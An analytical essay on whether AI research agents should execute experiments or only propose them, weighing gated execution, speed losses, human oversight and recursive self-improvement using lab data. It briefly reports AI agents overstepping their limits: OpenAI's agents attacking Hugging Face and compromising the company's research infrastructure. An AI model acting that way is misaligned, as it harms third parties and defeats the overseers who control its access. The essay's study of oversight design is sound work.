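*Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool could also advise its user to make it an agent. The best plan makes good use of the available resources, and the AI system is one of them. An assistant asked how to finish 40 experiments by Friday might correctly recommend that it run them itself. Despite the paper's title, this can happen without the assistant wanting anything, as long as the plan is sound and the user follows it.

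Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that users want agents and investors are excited about them. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a discussion 11 years after Karnofsky proposed tool AI, one participant credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

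With agents at work throughout Anthropic and OpenAI by late 2026, their adoption is hard to dispute, but it mostly supports the economic argument. Companies would switch to agents that merely saved their staff time, so the switch is not good evidence that acting improves a system's ideas.

### Many services instead of one agent

The best general reply predates most of this evidence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler accepts that AI systems will do nearly all research tasks but denies that this requires a general agent with its own goals. He describes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of the services develop new services. Agents are among the products, but none of them drives progress.

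In Drexler's account, AI research speeds up because developers automate its tasks one by one, without any system having to rewrite itself. He expects the pressure for efficiency to help keep each service on its task, since straying wastes resources and developers select for performance.

Drexler also thinks people can keep control without slowing the work, and he distinguishes three roles. People who *participate* carry out steps inside the research loop and may delay it. People who *guide* set the objectives and assess the results. People who *monitor* watch the flow of information and resources, and the capabilities of what the research produces, so that they can intervene. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop, so he would keep both and make participation optional.

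Drexler concedes most of what Branwen says about action. He expects systems that study cancer biology to perform experiments in particular laboratories, and he sees no need for a person to take part in each round of basic AI research. For fast "tactical" decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, he agrees that competition will favour direct control by AI. He reserves strategic decisions for people, because the stakes are higher and there is more time. He reasons that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

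Launching a ten-minute training run is tactical under that division, so Drexler's model doesn't support a rule that a person must launch it. Choosing a research programme or committing the company's machines to a run of several months looks strategic, and for those decisions an AI system could keep proposing while people decide. His model defends human authority over research, which is different from limiting an assistant to proposals.

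Drexler also has an answer to the YouTube problem, which is that developers could judge advice by what would happen if the client followed it, and give no credit for getting the client to follow it. An adviser optimised this way gains nothing from manipulation. He admits that the market may instead reward the advice people find most appealing, which is often harmful.

Two developments have made Drexler's model less reassuring than it was in 2019. He pictured many specialised systems, but developers built general models and gave the same model many jobs. Instructions and permissions limit what such a "service" does, but the underlying model could do much else. Drexler also argued that research on basic AI technology could safely run fast because it need not affect the outside world directly. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that this separation has to be enforced, and that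 a leading developer has failed to enforce it.

### The safety cost of doing without agents

Some developers also claim that giving up agents would be dangerous. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety or alignment research. It hopes that such systems could help solve alignment, secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. If alignment researchers had to run every experiment themselves, they would be slower to learn how to control systems that other people were still improving.

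How much this matters depends on who else gives up agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that without agents, alignment researchers need four years to learn how to make a powerful system safe and capability researchers need five years to build it. The safety work then finishes a year early. If agents double the speed of both groups, the safety work takes two years and building the system takes two and a half, so the safety work still finishes first, but only by six months.

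If only the alignment researchers give up agents, they finish 18 months after the system arrives, which is the outcome that worries OpenAI. If everybody gives up agents, the one-year margin returns. If agents triple the speed of capability research but only double that of alignment research, the system arrives after 20 months and the safety work finishes after 24, so everybody using agents is worse than nobody using them. The argument is therefore strong against a safety team giving up agents on its own, but weak against a rule that binds all developers.

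OpenAI does not claim to know which of these cases is real. It warns that progress in alignment may not keep pace with capabilities and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It also says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people doing the research. Kahn reports that over the same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

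OpenAI's figures on faster coding and more frequent experiments cover its whole research organisation, so they do not show that agents speed up alignment work as much as other research. The company also has an obvious commercial interest in the conclusion. Faster alignment research is only useful if people can trust it, so Bengio's worry about asking an untrusted agent to help design its successors applies here too.

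A developer might use agents for alignment research and keep people in charge of every capability experiment. That division would be hard to maintain because the two kinds of research overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and a better research agent. OpenAI's stated aim is a single automated researcher that advances both deep learning and alignment.

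## The case for letting agents run some steps and not others

If dividing research by subject is impractical, a developer can still divide it by step. Under gated execution, agents act freely within set bounds and people make the most important decisions. OpenAI describes its own practice in roughly this way, with agents writing code and helping to run experiments while people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

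Supporters of gated execution agree with Branwen that having a person start every small run is wasteful, and with Bengio that people should not leave AI systems to build their successors unsupervised. But they think "execution" covers too many different things for one rule. It includes releasing a model to millions of users, which nobody can fully undo, as well as starting a ten-minute test that anyone can repeat for a few dollars.

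Researchers at Meta reach a similar position because they consider self-improving AI "fraught with danger for humankind". They would rather have people and AI systems develop better AI together, which they call co-improvement. In *Import AI 437*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called their paper's goal sensible but possibly hard to achieve.

Drug companies have a more practical reason, since they answer to regulators. In R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, says these companies are converging on a hard rule that a person must review a language model's output before it reaches any outside system that matters. A model may draft a report, for example, but a person must review it before it goes to an agency.

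Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an agent can't be held morally responsible for its work, so the scientists who use it must oversee it carefully, disclose what it did and answer questions about the results. That allows an agent to do a great deal by itself, as long as a person can account for the work afterwards.

### Six phases and who acts in each

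A developer who wants to limit which steps agents run needs a list of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI compiled one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), taking the idea from O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists was too vague, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks of its own and grouped them into the six phases that OpenAI later used to classify its agents' output.

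"Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. "Design" covers research ideas and engineering specifications, and "build" covers code and data sets. "Run" covers training and test runs, hardware, and serving models to users. "Analyse" means making sense of experiments, models, deployments and other people's work, and "communicate" covers findings, feedback, status and decisions.

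The table shows who would act in each phase. The gated column gives one version among many.

| Phase | Proposal-only | Gated | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | AI suggests, a person chooses | AI suggests, a person chooses | Agent chooses, within a general goal |
| Design | AI drafts, a person selects | Agent settles small experiments, a person approves large ones | Agent designs |
| Build | AI writes code, a person tests it | Agent writes and tests code | Agent writes and tests code |
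| Run | A person runs everything | Agent runs within a budget, a person approves large runs and releases | Agent runs everything |
| Analyse | AI writes the script and interprets results that a person supplies | Agent runs the analysis, a person judges the conclusion | Agent analyses and acts on the conclusion |
| Communicate | AI drafts, a person sends | Agent reports to its team, a person approves what goes outside | Agent reports to people and other agents |

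In this version of gated execution, agents only propose in the "decide" phase and act directly in the "build" phase. The "run" phase is harder to assign because it includes both the ten-minute test and the public release. Giving the whole phase to people would be too strict for the test, and giving it to agents would be too loose for the release, so the gate has to fall within the phase, for example at a limit on machine time.

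### Work that can't be handed over in pieces

Some research tasks end in a product that someone else can use. If an assistant writes a script to analyse last week's results, a researcher can read it, try it on old data where she knows the answer, and run it whenever she likes. The script is the same whoever runs it, so the only loss is the delay before she runs it.

Other tasks consist of taking action. Epoch AI's list includes "monitoring runs", which means watching a training run, catching problems as they appear and fixing them. Suppose the model's errors suddenly increase at 3 a.m. during a run on 1,000 processors. Someone has to judge whether the problem will correct itself. If it won't, they may need to return to the last saved version, skip some faulty data and lower the learning rate. An assistant might recommend these steps at 3:01, but if nobody reads the recommendation until 8:00,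 the run may have wasted 5,000 processor-hours.

Debugging on a live cluster, a large group of machines working together, is similar. A job freezes because one machine in 500 has stopped responding. An engineer runs perhaps forty commands while the fault comes and goes, and couldn't write them down in advance because each one depends on the reply to the last.

In interactive probing of a model, each question also depends on the previous reply. A tester checking whether a model will give dangerous advice can start from 100 questions that an assistant wrote, but the question that exposes the flaw is often an unlisted follow-up to an odd answer. Adaptive search is a mixed case because a script can handle it until a result calls for an option nobody listed.

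In these cases, a proposal-only rule means the person must run all forty commands herself. She can try to understand each one before typing it, which may take all night, or she can paste them in as they arrive and add almost no judgement.

Gated execution avoids this by setting bounds on the whole activity. An agent watching a training run might be allowed to go back to a saved version and lower the learning rate, but not to change the training data, extend the run or touch another team's machines. It can then respond in a minute, and a person still decides anything outside the bounds.

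OpenAI's researchers used agents notably more for monitoring runs and for technical help between January and August 2026. Staff report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them.

The bounds are hard to set because an agent needs wide access to infrastructure to repair it. OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A limit tight enough to prevent serious damage might also stop an agent from fixing a frozen cluster, and it is hard to know whether it will before the cluster freezes.

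### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how far its own division of work has shifted towards AI, using an index built on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task, and at level 1 it is an occasional convenience. At level 2 it assists, while a person leads most of the work and reviews everything. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together.

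At Level 4, "leads", the person's part shrinks to supervising, correcting the AI system's course and approving what it produces. Mint explains that at Level 5, "autonomous", an AI system would notice a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution with no person involved.

A hypothetical broken data pipeline shows the difference between the top two levels. At level 4, Claude finds the fault, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. At level 5, it would deploy the repair without asking. If the engineer has only Claude's own tests to go on, her approval can't be much more reliable than those tests.

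By August, when Claude led 26% of the measured work, more than 90% had reached level 3 or above and none had reached level 5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic arrived at these figures by sampling internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and extracting about 15,000 model development tasks. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

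Claude did much of the work, described it and graded it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the problem of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the same scale "quite subjective". If Anthropic rated both months the same way, the rise from below 1% in February is harder to dismiss than the 26% figure itself.

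Even perfect ratings would not show how many approval gates remain, because the scale measures how much of a task AI does, not what it has permission to do. A researcher who gets a complete analysis script from a single request, approves it and runs it herself could fairly say that AI led the writing of that script, although it executed nothing. An agent with access to an entire cluster might also "lead" a task. For the dispute over execution rights, it would be more useful to know which actions Anthropic's agents can't take without a person's approval.

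### Where scientists would put the limits

Developers set their gates with their own products and schedules in mind. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, interviewed 17 scientists in other fields, across the natural, applied and social sciences, about where they would put theirs for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Many were happy to hand over time-consuming work such as processing large data sets, writing code, documenting procedures and routine administration.

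Scientists in the Ai2 study did not agree on which steps to leave to AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) mentions a biologist who declined to use AI to generate research ideas and an anthropologist who saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if AI reviewed someone else's unpublished work. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. It might make sense for an experienced scientist to automate a procedure that a trainee would learn from doing by hand.

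A proposal-only rule fits these preferences badly, because it gives AI the part the biologist wanted to keep. Other scientists evidently feel differently. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. When the scientists were exploring new directions, they often asked it to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of its answers, and more often when the request needed more expertise. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, and people who sign up for a research plan are probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

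The scientists Ai2 interviewed wanted to check how an agent worked as well as what it produced. They wanted to know which sources it had left out, whether it had followed the method they asked for and which files it had opened. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. It suggests keeping records of agents' actions and giving researchers detailed control over access to data. It also proposes tests in which an agent would lose points for opening files without permission, even if its code worked, but it has not yet developed them.

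The seventeen interviews suggest that a single rule for what agents may do would suit few fields, since the limits people want depend on the data, the task and how much the researcher already knows. But seventeen interviews are too few to show what scientists in general think, and Ai2 calls the study exploratory.

### Weak and strong recursion

AI research raises a further worry, because the agents' work goes into building the next agents. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in a personal capacity, distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the equipment for laying more track. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. Ball believes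 no technology has ever done this.

He accepts that weak recursion could be very fast and could make the leading systems considerably more dangerous. He therefore wants outside evaluators in the largest companies, published reports of worrying incidents, and audits. But he wouldn't ban weak recursion, partly because developers also use AI to monitor agents and study alignment. He would use the law to prevent strong recursion, and he wants people to keep control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

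Ball was responding to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Ball asks who specified the tasks, and suspects it was usually human researchers following managers' goals, which would make this weak recursion. However, "well-specified" seems to describe the tasks on which METR judged the models' abilities, rather than the research tasks that staff gave them. If so, the phrase is little evidence of who planned the research.

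Other evidence supports him better. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI's finding that high-level planning is a minimal share of its agents' output also supports him, but less strongly than it appears to. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and a decision to abandon a research programme takes far fewer tokens than the code for one experiment.

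Ball's distinction supports gated execution in general more than any particular gate. It allows agents to run experiments as long as people really decide what to build next. The most important boundary is therefore in the "decide" phase, where proposal-only and gated rules already require the same thing.

### A line that keeps moving

People who favour a proposal-only rule can object that gated execution has no natural stopping point. A team might let agents start runs of up to 10 processor-hours, raise the limit to 20 after a month of good results, and later raise it to 100. No single increase looks like the moment when people gave up control, and each approval may be more routine than the last. The division of work can change quickly, as the rise in Anthropic's index between February and August shows.

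In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a much more pessimistic conclusion than Ball from the same METR study. He sees no clear bottleneck before full recursive self-improvement and says that by naive extrapolation it is less than a year away. If he is right, weak recursion would turn into strong recursion with few clear signs of the change. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

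The people who approve large experiments may also become worse at judging them. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study, suggested that automation might stall because researchers need to be closely familiar with the details of an implementation. If agents do the building and running anyway, the people approving large experiments will know less about how the small ones worked, and so will lose some of the knowledge they need to decide well.

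The objection about stopping places also applies to a proposal-only rule. With a script for successive halving, for example, a person types one command and software makes every later choice. A strict rule would have to limit how much one command may set in motion, and that limit can also rise over time. Still, "a person starts everything" is easier for staff to remember and for an auditor to check than a long list of permissions. A gated rule needs limits that the research team can't change without approval from somebody outside it.

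### Time spent waiting at the gate

People who favour direct-acting agents object that gates still slow the work too much. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, a problem the company describes as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. An agent that can run tests would shorten the backlog, but it would also give people more results to check.

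The delay an approval gate adds depends on how often agents reach it. Suppose a project needs forty 15-minute runs, one after another, and each approval takes an hour. The project takes 10 hours with no gates, 50 if a person must approve every run, and 12 if she approves them in batches of twenty. Gated execution keeps most of the speed here, but only because agents can do twenty runs in a row without needing a decision from her.

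In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Researchers therefore found other uses for most of the freed computing power, but the figures don't show whether they learned as much from experiments on the other models.

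## How much speed is lost when people run the experiments

A half-hour wait for approval adds little to a three-day training run, but it is six times as long as a five-minute test. How much a proposal-only rule slows research therefore depends mainly on how long the experiments run and how soon a person responds when one ends.

### The length of one cycle

One cycle of the research loop has up to three parts. The experiment runs for a time r. The AI system then takes a time a to read the result and prepare the next experiment. If a person has to start that experiment, she adds a delay h, which includes the time before she notices the proposal as well as the time she spends reading it. A direct-acting agent needs r + a for each cycle and a proposal-only assistant needs r + a + h, so the rule makes each cycle longer by a factor of

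1 + h / (r + a).

Suppose a run lasts five minutes, the AI system needs one minute between runs, and the person takes half an hour to respond because she has other work to do. The agent finishes a cycle every six minutes and runs overnight, so it completes 240 in 24 hours. The assistant's cycle takes 36 minutes, so it completes about 13 in an eight-hour working day. The agent therefore completes 18 times as many, a factor of six because the assistant waits for the person and a factor of three because nobody is at work for the other 16 hours.

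She could recover most of the daytime loss by responding faster. If she started every run within a minute, the assistant would complete 68 cycles in an eight-hour working day, compared with the agent's 80. But she would have to start a run every seven minutes and could do little else.

With a 72-hour run, the same half-hour adds less than 1%. If the run ends just as she goes home, the result also waits 16 hours overnight, and the cycle becomes about 23% longer. A result that arrived on a Friday evening could wait 64 hours, making the cycle about 90% longer. A team can avoid some of this delay by choosing when to start. A 72-hour run that begins on Monday morning ends on Thursday morning, when people are there to read the result.

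The table gives the length of a proposal-only cycle as a multiple of the agent's.

| Length of run | With a 30-minute wait | With a 30-minute wait and a 16-hour night |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 | 166 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 | 17 |
| 8 hours | 1.06 | 3.1 |
| 72 hours | 1.01 | 1.23 |

With five-minute runs, only the last cycle of the day has to wait overnight. But an eight-hour run that starts at nine ends at five, so every result waits until morning. An agent can complete almost three of these runs a day, and the assistant only one.

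### Why the cost grows as machines improve

Branwen relied on Amdahl's law when he argued that human overseers hold up fast software. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, this factor can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

In the assistant's 36-minute cycle, the machines and the AI system take six minutes, so p is one-sixth. Even if they took no time, the cycle would still last 30 minutes, and research would go only 1.2 times as fast. If faster chips and a faster model cut those six minutes to 36 seconds, the agent would become ten times faster, but the assistant's cycle would fall only from 36 minutes to 30.6. During working hours, the agent would then be 51 times as fast as the assistant, up from six times. A rule that slows research only a little today could therefore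 slow it a great deal in a few years, even if people respond as quickly as ever.

The same law also limits how much time a whole project loses. A project might take 100 days with agents, with ten spent on five-minute runs and 90 on long runs, meetings and other work that the rule hardly affects. The project would take 150 days if the short runs took six times as long, and 270 if they took 18 times as long. But if short runs took up 50 of the original 100 days, even a sixfold slowdown in those runs would stretch the project to 350 days.

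To predict how much speed it would lose, a developer would need to know how its research time divides between short cycles and everything else. OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' work by tokens doesn't show this.

### Running experiments in batches

A proposal-only assistant can propose many runs at once. At 5 p.m., it can hand over a script with 192 variations of a training set-up, each lasting five minutes. A person starts the script and goes home, and the last run finishes at 9 the next morning. An agent that acts directly would complete only 160 cycles in those 16 hours, because it spends a minute after each run deciding what to do next. If only the number of experiments matters, batching makes up for all the speed lost by having a person start the runs, and slightly more.

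The assistant loses the chance to use one result to choose the next run. Say a team wants to find the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. The agent tries the middle of the plausible range, then the middle of whichever half contains the limit, and so on. Eight runs narrow the range to 1/256 of its original width and take 48 minutes. A batch of 192 evenly spaced runs, all chosen in advance, takes all night and narrows it only to 1/193.

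A script could do this halving, as it could run successive halving. Batching therefore loses the most speed when the results call for steps that nobody thought to script.

### Seven hundred experiments in two days

Autoresearch, a system that the AI engineer Andrej Karpathy described in March 2026, is a real example of research with very short runs. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for up to five minutes and checks a single score. If the score improves, later experiments build on the change; otherwise, the agent undoes it.

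Karpathy let the agent run for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. He then made the same 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, reports that training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. It also reports a rate of roughly 12 experiments an hour on one graphics processor. At that rate the agent would have run only about 576 experiments in 48 hours, so Karpathy may have used more hardware, or some runs may have ended early.

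At 36 minutes a cycle, a person starting each of the 700 runs would have needed 420 working hours, or more than ten weeks. Running four overnight batches of 175 would have taken four days, but would have left only three chances to learn from one batch before writing the next.

The agent kept only 20 changes, so the code that later experiments built on changed only 20 times. If the agent learned nothing from the failed experiments, a person could have stepped in about 20 times instead of 700, and at three batches a day the work would have taken about a week. But failed experiments are usually informative, and the reported results don't show how much the agent learned from them.

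Autoresearch is also close to the best case for an agent. Each test used few resources, success was measured by a single number, and a bad change wasted at most five minutes. The loss of speed would be smaller in research where people spend a week debating what a result means.

### How much OpenAI's agents do alone

OpenAI has measured agents on a much wider range of research. In its September 2026 account, it counted every eight hours of its agents' combined running time as one agent-workday. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the time people worked.

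OpenAI's updated figures of 18 November showed each researcher running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with September's, because calendar days include weekends. If everyone worked a five-day week, it would equal about eight agent-workdays per human workday. It is also equivalent to nearly two agents per researcher running day and night.

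Many researchers run more than two agents at a time. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds had at least four running at once during busy periods, and over 10% had at least 16. A proposal-only rule would be hard to combine with running this many agents. Suppose each assistant needs five minutes of a person's time every 36 minutes. Four assistants would take up 33 minutes of every hour. Sixteen would need 133 minutes an hour, so proposals would pile up and the half-hour delay would keep growing.

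Agent-workdays are a poor guide to progress, because an hour spent on a failed attempt counts as much as one that produces a discovery. The number of experiments is only a little better. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter in August were the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly.

Success rates are closer to what a developer needs to know. For the September account, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and grouped the rest by how long a person would probably have taken. In the November update, OpenAI estimated that from March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

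OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The models improved less than the figures indicate if researchers learned to give agents the work that agents do well, but more if growing confidence led them to hand over harder work.

The rates also vary a great deal by task.

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
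| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models and serve them to users | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar spread. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. It adds that an agent's apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

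A proposal-only rule reserves launching runs for people, but OpenAI's agents succeed at this step alone only about a third of the time, so people already have to help with many launches. Agents do best at monitoring runs, where a person who had to make every correction herself would struggle to keep up. A developer that let its agents monitor runs but not start them would therefore keep their most reliable help.

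The comparison between 240 cycles and 13 assumed that an agent never needs help. If it completes a share q of its cycles alone and otherwise waits for a person, its average cycle takes

r + a + (1 − q)h.

With the five-minute run and half-hour delay, an agent that succeeds 79% of the time needs 12.3 minutes per cycle, which makes it about three times as fast as the assistant during working hours. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time needs 25.5 minutes and is only 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's rates apply to whole tasks, some of them hours long, so the success rate for a single short cycle could be quite different. The calculation also leaves out failures that nobody notices. Still, an agent that often needs human help loses most of its advantage, and at night it may sit idle until someone arrives.

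### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

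These are striking answers from people who know the work, and whose median use of agents by October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But nobody actually had to give up a colleague or a processor, and an employee may value an agent for doing tedious work even if the project would finish about as quickly without it. The 2024 model in the smaller poll was also much weaker than the newest one, so a researcher could prefer the newest one entirely for its better code and advice.

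The effect on OpenAI's models looks smaller than the growth in agent use. The company tracks its progress with a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. iXBT reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, although the two rates cover overlapping periods and come from different versions of the index. Agent running time, by contrast, increased elevenfold. Amdahl's law would predict a gap like this, because agents speed up some parts of research while others still wait for computing power or a decision.

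### Two years of progress in one

METR's November assessment of Anthropic found a larger effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR staff examined the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key employees. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the same index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

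METR estimates that AI use accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, but is very unsure of that number. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In the findings Mowshowitz quotes, METR says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past and had no control group, such as a similar company that went without agents for a year. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look better. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work.

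Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from fully checking the attribution to AI. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates. METR has less reason than Anthropic to make the result look good because it takes no payment for this work, though the companies it evaluates supply access and tokens. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with open data.

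Anthropic's staff gave METR much higher estimates of their own productivity. Those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these figures, which came partly from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. The figures could still be consistent with Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8.

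When asked how much AI helps them, people may also report the time it saves, while the company cares about the extra value they create. METR (2026) distinguished between the two in a survey of technical workers. For example, a researcher can use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than before, but the dashboard may add little to her project.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. METR (2026) separately cautions that the amount of code is hard to translate into research productivity.

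METR also learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, rather than by making fully autonomous contributions. An agent that runs code for hours under a researcher's direction also counts as assistance, so a proposal-only rule could deprive Anthropic's researchers of a lot of help even though they still direct the work.

### The same model without execution rights

These studies compare agents with less AI, older AI or people working by hand. No published study appears to have compared an agent with the same model limited to proposals. Some of the speed that Anthropic gained must come from better code and better suggestions, which a proposal-only assistant would also provide. Withholding execution rights would therefore lose less than the full gain from AI.

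It can still serve as a rough ceiling. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration METR measured, then without it, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. Researchers with a proposal-only assistant should do no worse than that, since they could always ignore the assistant. On these figures, the rule would slow progress by at most about 38%. The true ceiling could be higher, partly because Anthropic's staff had begun using agents before October 2025, and it would rise as agents improved. But 38% is far less than the eighteenfold loss in the five-minute example, probably because so much of a large developer's research involves work other than short runs.

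A direct test would give the same model and the same amount of machine time to several groups. A developer could choose 60 real research tasks, 20 with runs of about five minutes, 20 with runs of about an hour and 20 with runs of about eight hours. Different researchers would then attempt each task under four arrangements:

- The agent launches every run itself.
- The model proposes each run, and a researcher reads the proposal and starts it.
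- The model proposes batches, and a researcher starts each batch.
- The agent launches every run itself, but software holds each launch for as long as researchers typically take to respond, including nights.

The delayed agent separates the effect of waiting from the effect of the researchers' judgement. If it does worse than the agent that acts at once, waiting hurts performance. If researchers who start each run do better than the delayed agent, their review of the proposals helps, perhaps because they stop bad experiments; otherwise, they add only delay. The batches would show how much of the lost speed a team can recover by asking for approval less often.

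Independent judges would grade the results without knowing which arrangement produced them. They would compare the groups after the same number of days and again after the same number of runs, since an assistant could learn more from each experiment and still finish later. The developer would also have to count the hours its people spent and let them practise under each arrangement first, because researchers who have worked with agents all year might otherwise be slow at starting runs just from being out of the habit.

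The test would involve 240 attempts, which is expensive, but a company whose researchers each have several agents running every day could afford it. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August can't substitute for this test, because researchers could move their experiments to other models. A proper test would have to use the same model throughout and change only who is allowed to start the run.

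## Whether ideas stay good without experimental feedback

Comparing only speed assumes that an assistant's proposals are as good as an agent's. Branwen's argument about intelligence gives a reason to doubt this, because an assistant that can only propose learns how its last idea turned out only if somebody reports back. If it waits half an hour for a run and then proposes the wrong next run, the proposal-only rule has delayed the research by more than half an hour.

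### Why a convincing idea can fail

An idea is plausible if an informed reader expects it to work, and effective if it does work. Suppose an assistant proposes to make a language model reason more efficiently by penalising long answers during training. The argument is clear and the experiment is easy to run. But the trained model might get worse because it has learned to leave out steps it needed. A reader could suspect this, but finding out would take a training run.

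The difference matters more when someone picks the best-looking idea from a long list. Treat a reader's rating as the idea's true effectiveness plus an error, and suppose that the two vary independently along bell curves, with variances E and N. An idea that the reader rates d points above average will then turn out, on average, to be

d × E / (E + N)

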